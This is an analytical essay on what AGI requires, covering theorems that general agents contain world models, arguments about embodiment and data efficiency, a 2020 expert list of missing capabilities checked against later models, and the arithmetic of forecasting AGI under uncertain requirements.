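In an environment with two states and two buttons, two bits are enough to record the better button in each state, but not how often it works. An agent can therefore do one thing perfectly while knowing very little. It needs a detailed model only when it faces many different goals, which also distinguishes a general system from a narrow one.

Agents whose goals all concern only the next step are exempt from needing a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't narrow down any transition probability. To turn the lamp on with its next press, an agent must know that red is the better button, but not whether red works 70% or 20% of the time. This exemption is little help in building AGI without a world model, because nearly every definition of AGI includes tasks that take more than one step.

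The regret bound is a more serious limitation, because it applies to the agent's worst goal. Imagine a person who believes that the red button works 65% of the time, when it actually works 70% of the time. Offered a bet on a thousand presses, she would bet on at most 655 successes, and she would win that bet about one time in a thousand. Her δ is then above 0.999, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about her beliefs, although her estimate is close. People have rough estimates like this for most things they deal with. A definition of AGI based on human breadth can therefore justify requiring a rough model, but not the precise one that near-perfect success on long goals would need.

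Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the bound holds only on average. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the extraction method still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Because these agents planned with an explicit world model from the start, the experiment tests the extraction method but is not evidence that agents built without such a model acquire one.

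Some of the other assumptions are also unrealistic. Real environments don't always allow a return to an earlier state. A surgeon, for example, cannot restore a patient to their earlier condition and try again. The error limit is also too loose for rare events. An accident that happens once in a thousand attempts has a probability of 0.1%, but the error limit at depth 21 is about one percentage point, ten times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the regret bound and still know nothing about the accident.

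Cifuentes drops two assumptions by extending the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. The random agents need a δ below 0.5, because an agent that decides every either-or bet by coin toss does at least half as well as the best possible agent while revealing nothing. The extension to hidden states is less convincing as a claim about real agents. Its goals refer to states the agent may be unable to detect, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Because the agent has unlimited time, acting at random after its first choice works as well as any other strategy. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the result false.

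### Causal models

An earlier result concerns changes in the environment rather than the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities involved.

An agent can use a barometer's needle to predict rain without knowing whether the needle affects the weather or the weather affects the needle. It needs that knowledge to adapt if someone glues the needle in place, which breaks the correlation. An agent that understood the causal direction would know that the needle was now useless and that the chance of rain hadn't changed. In the proof, an imaginary questioner changes the environment in many ways, records when the agent's best decision changes, and uses those points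 to identify the causal diagram.

The model recovered from an optimal agent is exact, except in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. But their theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images or predicting prices, which excludes most of what people expect an agent to do.

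### A world model is not necessarily a module

The conference version of the 2025 paper was titled *General agents need world models*, but the current title replaces "need" with "contain". The new word is better because "need" suggests a component that engineers have to install. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not where it is stored, what form it takes or whether the agent uses it to plan. Millions of weights with no obvious internal map would satisfy the theorem, and so would a conventional database.

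In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained language-model-style networks to predict the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, the result looked nothing like Manhattan. Forcing detours also made its performance much worse. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the true map.

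Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the same network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. Editing that activity to encode a position next to the destination could make the network complete the journey from there. The network also had an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant goals.

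The network failed because it stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for its current position weakened, another intersection's pattern took over, and the network made a turn that was legal only there. Strengthening the correct signal restored much of its performance. A system can therefore have a good world model and still navigate badly, so a failed behavioural test is weak evidence that the model is missing. The network learned the streets by predicting turns, without being given a map or a special module for holding one.

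Yann LeCun's proposal goes further than the theorem. His 2022 position paper describes an architecture with separate modules for perception, memory, goals, action and world modeling. The world model predicts the results of possible actions in an abstract form, so the system can compare plans before acting. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that his recent paper with Goldfeder and others calls world models and self-supervised learning the most promising path. The same paper argues that when models generate text one piece at a time, their errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

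That objection assumes that the system can't notice and correct its mistakes, but today's agents sometimes do. It also applies to LeCun's own design, because a planner that simulates many steps ahead builds each prediction on the last. Richens and colleagues make this point to explain why deeper goals require more accurate models. LeCun may be right that a dedicated module would learn faster or plan better. That would make his architecture a good route to AGI, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is the only one.

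Developers sometimes cite the theorem as though it showed that engineers must add a world model separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) treats it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then argues that world modelling is a missing piece and trains a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work. The simulator may be very useful for training. But if every sufficiently general agent has a world model, however the agent was built, engineers don't have to add one. Richens and colleagues themselves favour explicit world models on practical grounds. They argue that if a system has to learn how its environment works anyway, engineers may as well tackle that problem directly and get a system that is easier to inspect.

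*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning does not require a world model, because mathematics, logic and many puzzles follow explicit rules. This is compatible with the theorem, because a program that only proves mathematical statements could reason well without knowing how anything outside mathematics behaves, but it would not be general.

### Does thought require a body?

People who say that AGI needs a body may only mean that its work includes physical jobs. If the definition of AGI covers plumbing and nursing, a general system has to control some kind of body, even if it is a rented robot. This requirement comes from the definition, so it no longer applies if the definition covers only computer work.

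Other people mean that no system could understand the world, or reason well about it, without having sensed and acted in it. People often cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in support. They raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its partner rode in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked could judge depth normally afterwards. The passengers recovered within days once they could move freely. Movement evidently helps an animal learn to see, but the tests measured how well vision guided the kittens' paws, so they don't show whether a system without a body could draft a contract.

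Evidence about colour suggests otherwise. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar various colours are, and the answers of people blind from birth gave roughly the same colour circle as those of sighted people. The blind participants must have learned these relations from language. Abdou and others found in 2021 that language models trained only on text also represent colour words in an arrangement that partly matches human perception. *Measuring AI Reasoning* argues more generally that language can supply a great deal of structure even in domains that appear to require a world model. The blind participants and the models may not know what red looks like, but a critic who objects on those grounds would have to name a task that requires this knowledge, other than telling colours apart by sight.

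The argument for a body does not show that a body is strictly required. An agent needs information about how physical things behave to achieve physical goals, but the theorem places no condition on where that information comes from. It could come from the agent's own movements, or from books, videos, a simulator or the records of other robots.

The 2024 theorem suggests a better argument. Passive observation usually can't show what causes what, because many causal diagrams fit the same correlations. The most direct way to tell them apart is to act on the world and watch the result. The action doesn't have to involve a body, though. A software agent intervenes when it changes a line of code and runs the program again, and a scientific paper reports interventions that somebody else made. So there is a good case that a general system needs information from interventions, but a much weaker one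 that it must have moved through space to get it.

Physical experience may still be the easiest way to learn some things, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, which few people have written down. But that knowledge is mostly useful for handling glasses, so lacking it would disqualify a system only under definitions of AGI that include physical work.

### Learning from little data

François Chollet turned his idea of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form, it is:

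intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are what the system has before it starts, such as built-in knowledge of objects. Experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems start with priors worth 10 units and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. The quicker learner scores 50 times as high, although an employer could not tell them apart from their finished work alone.

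Under this definition, a slow learner cannot be highly intelligent, however much it can do. But to establish that efficiency is strictly required, someone would have to show that a slow learner could not match the breadth of human abilities.

Language models are usually compared with children, who have heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. LeCun objects that this comparison leaves out vision. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large model. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so visual data can't explain why 100 million words are enough.

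Evolution is a better explanation, but it makes the comparison hard to score. A child starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped. Chollet's formula counts that inheritance as priors, but nobody knows what value to give them. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, so it can't contain a library of facts, though it could contain very good rules for learning. A language model starts from random weights, so it has to learn from its training data whatever a child inherits.

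A system that learns inefficiently can still learn a task, at greater expense, if it can get enough experience before the result stops being useful. If it can't, no amount of money will let it learn the task in time. Practice is almost unlimited for chess, formal proofs and much programming, because a computer can generate problems and check the answers. For a new client's tastes, a rare disease or a company's only merger, there may be only a handful of examples.

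Pretraining and later learning also need separate accounts. A developer pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over every task that follows:

total experience = pretraining + (number of tasks × experience per new task)

If pretraining costs $1 billion and customers give the system a million new jobs, pretraining adds $1,000 to the cost of each job. A general system can therefore be wasteful in pretraining as long as it then learns each new job quickly. Wasteful pretraining and quick learning seem compatible in current models. Astra, for example, needed fewer actions than the typical human player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, though its training was presumably wasteful. Comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions measures efficiency in pretraining, so it is the wrong comparison for deciding what generality requires.

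The task itself sets a minimum amount of experience for any learner. Someone who knows nothing about the lamp must press the red button about 84 times to estimate its 70% success rate with a typical error of five percentage points. That figure follows from statistics and is the same for a child, an octopus and a language model. Only prior knowledge, such as experience with similar lamps, can reduce it.

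Richens and colleagues draw the related conclusion from their theorem that a system that can't learn beforehand how its environment works will have to learn some of it on the job, only as fast as the environment responds. This is the strongest case for treating data efficiency as a requirement, and it applies to much ordinary work. A thousand copies of a system can pool what they learn about tax law, but pooling doesn't give them more meetings with a client who comes in twice a year.

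## What became of experts' lists of missing capabilities

Most of the requirements proposed for AGI come from asking experts what current machines lack, and few have been proved necessary. Some of the experts' lists are now old enough to check against later machines.

A 2020 list is especially useful because it came with predictions about which capabilities would have to arrive first. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They called these warnings canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. A longer version, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), revised the results and covered in more detail what could go wrong with the method.

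### Thirty-four gaps in deep learning

Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 people. Fourteen worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and an expert on animal cognition. Cremer and Whittlestone asked them about the limitations of deep learning, the family of neural-network methods behind today's models. They thought it a mistake to ask experts directly for milestones on the way to HLMI, since nobody is trained to answer that question. Their opening questions included what deep learning would never be able to do and whether the interviewee saw limitations that others had missed.

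The interviews produced 34 limitations, and Cremer and Whittlestone turned each one into a milestone. For example, if an expert said that deep learning lacked causal reasoning, causal reasoning became a milestone on the path to HLMI. This treats a gap as something close to a requirement. The experts had HLMI in mind when they answered, so the list is not arbitrary, but nobody had to argue that a system without a given item would fall short of HLMI.

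Some of the 34 items are not abilities that a general system would need. Interpretability, for instance, is people's ability to understand what happens inside a network. Architecture search, in which a program chooses the design of a neural network, is a way of building AI. Language models have improved a great deal without it, using variations on a design that Google engineers published in 2017. Other items overlap, because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's terms. For example, "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data" are hard to tell apart.

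### Counting arrows

Cremer and Whittlestone then drew a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever they thought progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. They supposed, for example, that a system has to handle abstract concepts before it can reason about things it can't observe, and that this in turn matters for reasoning about causes. To find the canaries, they counted the arrows leaving each milestone:

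score of milestone i = number of milestones j with an arrow i → j

Two milestones came out on top in 2020:

- **Symbol-like representations** are abstract, discrete descriptions of the input whose parts a system can separate and reuse. Cremer and Whittlestone expected them to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and reuse it in new situations.

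They explained each arrow into and out of flexible memory. One leads in from symbol-like representations, because raw input is too bulky to store. Five lead out to capabilities that depend on memory. A system must retrieve and change what it has stored to reinterpret old data, and must do much the same to learn from changing data and to learn continually. In a "brittle" environment, where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, it has to remember what it did. Drawing an analogy requires comparing the present case with an earlier one.

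The score depends on how the list divides things up. If continual learning and learning from dynamic data are really one milestone, flexible memory has four outgoing arrows instead of five. The count also treats every arrow as equally strong. The mapping technique that Cremer and Whittlestone used allows each arrow a weight, wᵢⱼ, which would give:

weighted score of milestone i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

They did not set weights for the links. Five links weighted 0.1 would add up to 0.5, less than one link weighted 0.9, but a simple count ranks the five far higher. Counting only direct links also undervalues milestones early in a chain. If A leads only to B, and B leads to ten other milestones, B scores ten and A scores one, although all eleven later milestones depend on A.

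The 2021 version partly deals with this by also accepting bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a milestone that must be reached before an important later one. Calling a milestone a bottleneck is a much stronger claim than giving it many outgoing arrows, which may only mean that it makes later progress easier. The 2021 version also names a third canary, "positing unobservables", which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as the number of objects or a person's intentions.

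Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged weaknesses in their map and method. They had drawn the map themselves, although the method calls for a varied group of experts to debate it and vote if necessary. A poorly understood milestone probably consists of several smaller ones, and a newly discovered link could turn a different milestone into a canary. They expected maps to be least reliable for abstract events such as HLMI. The method also assumes a delay between the warning and the event it warns of, and that delay could be too short to be useful. They also worried that a good map might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. They still preferred a rough map to each researcher's private guess, and proposed testing the method's accuracy by using it and tracking its predictions.

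### Ten of the milestones in October 2026

The table below tracks ten of the 34. A dash means that Cremer and Whittlestone did not explain in words what they expected to come first.

| Milestone | State in October 2026 | Main evidence | Did the predicted prerequisite come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Met | GPT-3 wrote fluent news stories in 2020 | Symbol-like representations: possibly, but nobody could see them |
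| Reading comprehension | Largely met | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | – |
| Visual question answering | Met for ordinary pictures | Software passed the human score on a standard test in 2021 | – |
| Mathematical reasoning | Met | Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4 | Symbol-like representations: probably |
| Analogical reasoning | Partly met | Models solve letter puzzles, but do worse with scrambled alphabets | Flexible memory: only if the context window counts |
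| Efficient learning | Met for many new tasks, not for pretraining | Astra needed fewer actions than most people on most ARC-AGI-3 levels | – |
| Navigating brittle environments | Partly met | Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but 41.4% on AutomationBench | Flexible memory: yes |
| Causal reasoning | Unclear | Models work out the rules of new games, but often rely on causes that people have already described | Positing unobservables: hard to tell |
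| Continual learning | Missing from the weights | Agents learn through notes, and researchers dispute whether that is enough | Flexible memory: yes, if notes count |
| Conscious perception | Untestable so far | No agreed test exists | – |

Machines met several of these milestones in ways that few of the experts' descriptions suggest. The best example is efficient learning, by which the experts meant learning effectively from small amounts of data. Pretraining still takes vastly more text than a child hears, but a trained model can learn many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Whether machines have met this milestone therefore depends on whether it applies to pretraining or to learning from the prompt.

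AI had arguably reached the grammar milestone before the list appeared. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before Cremer and Whittlestone presented their paper, and readers could barely distinguish its short news articles from ones written by people. In August 2021, soon after that year's version of the paper, Alibaba reported 81.26% on a standard test of visual question answering, slightly above the human score of 80.83%. But the milestone covers any open-ended question about what an image shows or means, and four years later GPT-5 still lost most of the marks for visual processing. The reading comprehension milestone is also more demanding than the tests. The experts meant following themes and relationships between characters through long stories, while the tests on which GPT-5 got full marks include much simpler tasks. It is still unclear how reliably a model can follow a novel that was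 not in its training data.

Mathematical reasoning went furthest beyond expectations. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to need 22 years (until about 2045) to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years (until about 2050) to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites a collection of manuscripts that the company released on 6 October. The Next Web counted 722 of them and reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to check the work, so the two forecasts may not have failed yet, but machines can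 clearly develop proofs, which is what the 2020 milestone required.

Causal reasoning is harder to judge. The experts defined it as detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them. In 2023 Kıcıman and others found that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other in about 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature. But it used the variables' names rather than measurements, so it was probably reproducing known relations. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because a player must act in an unfamiliar game and observe what each action does. But those games have fixed rules, and success in them doesn't show that a model could find the cause of falling sales in a company's records.

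Most of what is still missing is learning over time. Of the ten capabilities, the 2020 list has held up best on continual learning, since models in ordinary use still have fixed weights. The list contains no evidence on whether AGI requires learning by updating the weights.

Conscious perception, "the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective", differs from the other nine because more progress would not necessarily settle whether a machine had it. Gurnee and colleagues found something like a workspace inside Claude, but that is evidence about how the model handles information, and theories of consciousness differ on whether such a workspace is enough for experience. If a machine without experience could do everything a conscious one can, no test of abilities could distinguish them, so a forecaster who required this milestone could never announce that AGI had arrived.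 Cremer and Whittlestone listed it as a milestone but left it off their map.

### Did the canaries give warning?

The experts' map placed symbol-like representations before grammar. When GPT-3 appeared, nobody could point to such representations inside it. Three years later, Feng and Steinhardt found that language models attach internal tags to objects and their properties, so a model that reads about a green square and a blue circle can keep the colours with the right shapes. This is a form of what the experts called variable binding. GPT-3 may well have had it too, in which case the map was right about the order. But forecasters could read GPT-3's fluent sentences years before researchers found the tags, so the tags gave no advance warning of grammar. They were more useful as a warning for mathematics, because researchers found them before models began doing research-level work.

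The experts also wanted these representations to be disentangled, meaning that a system can handle their components separately. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied learned the streets of Manhattan without this separation, although it got lost on some long journeys as a result. Separation would probably have helped it, and an arrow on the map indicates only that kind of help.

The prediction about flexible memory has held up better. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that an agent in a brittle environment must be able to recall its past actions and rewards. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this, because it scored much higher with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. That memory was outside the model's weights, but the milestone covers storing and reusing knowledge wherever a system keeps it. The result supports the arrow only in its weaker sense, because Astra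 still made progress in the games with much poorer memory.

Flexible memory is less convincing as a warning sign of analogical reasoning, because language models solved analogies within a single prompt, with no lasting memory. The prompt could count as memory, since the model could look back at every earlier example in it. But every language model has a context window, so flexible memory in that sense was present from the start and could not have served as a warning.

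A more general problem is that many of the milestones had a common cause. Training larger networks on more text improved grammar, reading, mathematics and analogies together, so one could appear before another just because it needed a smaller network. An arrow from one capability to another is misleading if both depend on scale and neither depends on the other.

One of the 34 milestones was "scalability", by which the experts meant that a system should learn new material without disproportionately more data, parameters or computing power. Developers made progress by using far more of all three.

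### Which milestone first, and by which method?

Experts had disagreed about the order of milestones long before this. In 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at an AGI conference when machines would pass a third-grade exam (for children of about nine), pass Turing's test, do Nobel-quality research and become superhuman. They published the results in 2011. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents saw a 50% chance of machines passing the exam by 2030, passing Turing's test by 2040 and doing the research by 2045.

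Those dates look like an agreed sequence, but Baum and his co-authors found strong disagreement about the order as well as the timing. Group medians can hide this. Suppose three experts give these dates for milestones A and B:

| Expert | A | B | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2050 | A |
| Second | 2040 | 2035 | B |
| Third | 2060 | 2045 | B |
| **Median** | **2040** | **2045** | **A** |

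A has the earlier median date, although two of the three experts expect B first. Cremer and Whittlestone rightly concluded from the earlier survey that their own map was only one possibility and that experts find many different relationships between milestones plausible.

In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. By then, language models also found written exams for nine-year-olds easy. If a five-minute conversation is long enough for Turing's test, machines reached both milestones earlier than the median estimates, and within a few years of each other rather than ten years apart.

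Müller and Bostrom asked about methods as well as dates. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 responses. The groups they approached were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any number of research approaches that "might contribute the most" to it:

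| Approach | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several cognitive functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with bodies | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knew of at the time | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
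| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever do it | 17.8% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

The three most popular answers all draw on the study of the mind or brain. Today's leading models owe much more to the next three, which are neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Respondents who chose all three of these have so far been right about how AI would advance, though the totals don't show how many did. It is also too early to conclude that these approaches matter most, because a machine that meets Müller and Bostrom's definition might still need something from the three most popular answers.

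Müller and Bostrom asked about methods partly to see whether experts' beliefs about the route to HLMI affected their forecasts. Someone who thinks a general system needs a body, for example, might give a later date. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. With 170 responses, the survey could have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign in the data that the experts based their dates on what they thought HLMI required.

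Experts still disagree about the route to AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a small online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In the poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they were. But 22.3% said that AGI already existed, so at least three people said this without also saying that current methods were enough to build it.

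### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence of how lists affect forecasts comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. These surveys use a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks separately about the "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is possible, so slow adoption by employers should not affect the answers.

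The 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, drew on 2,778 researchers. It is the survey that Aguilera Briones cites, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. If occupations consist of tasks, these dates are the wrong way round:

date for every occupation ≤ date for every task

The researchers who ran the survey noticed the problem. thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes their observation that HLMI seems either to imply "having already achieved FAOL" (full automation) or to come close to it. The blogger asks whether respondents really expected people to have AI that outperforms them at everything and then leave it largely unused for several generations.

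Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent was necessarily that inconsistent. But the difference is too large to be due to chance, so the wording must have affected the answers. People may have understood a "task" as something small and self-contained, such as translating a page, and an "occupation" as including the work of deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it. If so, the respondents who estimated a date for "every task" left out some of the hardest tasks.

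The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last to go. This draws attention to the slowest item on the list. It also encourages people to imagine machines taking over one job at a time. Suppose that each of 50 jobs has a 98% chance of being automatable by a certain date. If the chances were independent, the chance that all 50 were automatable would be:

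P(all 50) = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If a single general system did the work, the chances of automating each job would not be independent, because a machine that could do 49 of the jobs could probably do the last one or come close. The phrase "every task" may make people think of such a system, while a list of occupations makes them think of 50 separate engineering projects. Someone who forecasts AGI from a list of missing capabilities risks the same mistake of treating the items as separate, because one advance may supply several of them.

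Part of the gap may come from the statistics. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. If someone's highest probability is 30%, the curve's shape determines when it reaches 50%. A date as distant as 2116 is therefore likely to depend more on the choice of curve than 2047 does. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and showing how widely individual responses vary. Combining the answers gives a single forecast but can't show which question people answered more sensibly.

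*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the comparison harder to follow. It cites the gap as an example of how framing changes survey results, but defines HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much less demanding than the one the respondents saw. A gap of several decades would be easier to understand under the weaker definition, because doing most jobs adequately is easier than doing every job better and more cheaply than people.

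AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

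The latest figures come from 1,580 researchers, about 10% of those invited. The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also predate GPT-5. The organisers still cannot fully explain the gap, though they suggest differences in definition and wording may contribute.

Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for automating all tasks moved 18 years closer, and the date for automating all occupations moved 66 years closer. Respondents to both questions had seen the same progress in AI, so the distant date for occupations was probably never a firm estimate of how long the last jobs would take to automate.

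## Forecasting when the requirements are uncertain

A list of requirements makes AGI look too distant if it includes a task that isn't required, and too near if it leaves out one that is. A forecaster can't be sure that her list is right, so she needs to estimate the probability that it is, as well as the probability that AI will meet each requirement on it.

### Five requirements and a deadline

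Suppose a forecaster lists five requirements and thinks machines have a 70% chance of meeting each one by 2035. If the five are independent, the chance that machines meet all of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Now suppose she decides that each item has only an even chance of being a real requirement. An item holds up AGI only if AGI needs it and machines haven't achieved it, and the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. More generally, let qᵢ be the chance that AGI needs item i, and pᵢ the chance that machines achieve it by the deadline. If all of these are independent:

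P(no listed item holds up AGI) = [1 − q₁(1 − p₁)] × … × [1 − qₙ(1 − pₙ)]

For her five items, this gives 0.85⁵, or 44%. Her estimate has more than doubled, although she hasn't changed her mind about how fast any capability will improve.

If AGI also needs a sixth thing that isn't on her list, and machines have an 80% chance of achieving it by 2035, the figure falls again, from 44% to 35%. She can't work out the odds for something she hasn't thought of, but she can lower her estimate by about this much, and by more if earlier lists of the same kind turned out to be incomplete.

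The assumption of independence matters even more. If AGI needs all five items but they are completely dependent, machines will achieve either all of them or none, and the chance is 70%. The true chance is probably between 17% and 70%, since larger models have tended to improve at several things at once. If she gives even odds to complete independence and complete dependence, she gets 43%, almost the same as when she doubted half her list. Two forecasters can therefore reach the same number for unrelated reasons, and new evidence, such as evidence about memory, should change their forecasts by different amounts.

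All these figures are upper limits on the chance of AGI, because somebody would still have to combine the capabilities in one working system.

### Averaging over routes

The 44% is an average over the 32 possible lists of requirements that the five uncertain items can form, with each list weighted equally. This treats the items as unrelated, but they usually belong to particular routes to AGI, so several may be required or not required together. For example, if an agent with good notes can do everything AGI needs, neither learning in the weights nor a cure for catastrophic forgetting is required. In the extreme case, AGI is equally likely to need all five items or none of them, and the chance that nothing on the list delays AGI rises to 58%.

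It is often easier to think about whole routes. If wᵣ is the chance that route r is the one that works, and Pᵣ is the chance that developers complete it by the deadline if it does, then:

P(AGI by the deadline) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance to a route that needs only two of her items, and thinks there is a 49% chance that both will be ready by 2035. She gives 30% to a route that needs all five, and 20% to routes nobody has thought of, which she guesses have a 10% chance of succeeding by then. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 32%. She should average the probabilities and not the dates. If one route would lead to AGI in 2030 and the other in 2050, the average date is 2040, but neither route would lead to AGI in that year.

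This average is appropriate if only one route will work and she doesn't know which. If several would work and companies pursue them at the same time, the quickest one sets the date:

date of AGI ≥ the earliest, over all routes, of the date when machines meet that route's last requirement

Suppose one route needs items 1, 2 and 3, and another needs items 1, 2, 4 and 5. If each item independently has a 70% chance of being ready, the first route has a 34% chance of being ready and the second 24%. The chance that at least one route is ready is 42%. Treating the routes as independent would give 50%, which is too high because both routes fail if item 1 or item 2 is missing. Adding more routes that share those two items can't raise the chance above 49%. Strict requirements, which every route shares, therefore limit the forecast, while a delay to any other item matters only if the remaining routes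 are slow too.

### How long a task must an automated coder manage?

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relaxed one of the requirements in his forecast of an automated coder. An automated coder is much narrower than AGI. It is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The requirement used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 80% of the time.

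Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a horizon of three years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The lower requirement explains only part of that move. The group had also switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added results for three recent models. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. That brings the forecast forward by six months at the new rate and nearly nine at the old one, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. The effect is smaller if the doublings get faster over time.

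His colleague Eli Lifland, whose own median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he calculated that with Kokotajlo's other settings and a doubling time of 4.5 months, raising the requirement from one year to 125 moves the date from October 2028 to December 2029. The delay is only 14 months because the model assumes that progress speeds up. Going from one year to 125 requires about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. For a forecaster who rejected the assumption of a speedup, the disagreement about requirements would therefore matter more than twice as much.

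Lifland attributes the disagreement partly to reliability, since Kokotajlo thinks a company could make do with a less dependable coder. They also count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo's other argument, "escape velocity", is that an AI that can do month-long tasks doesn't yet need to do year-long ones if its horizon will reach a year before it has to do any. Lifland admits he doesn't fully understand this argument. It seems sound, but it replaces a requirement about what the system can do with one about how fast it improves. If progress stalled, the system would be left with tasks it couldn't finish.

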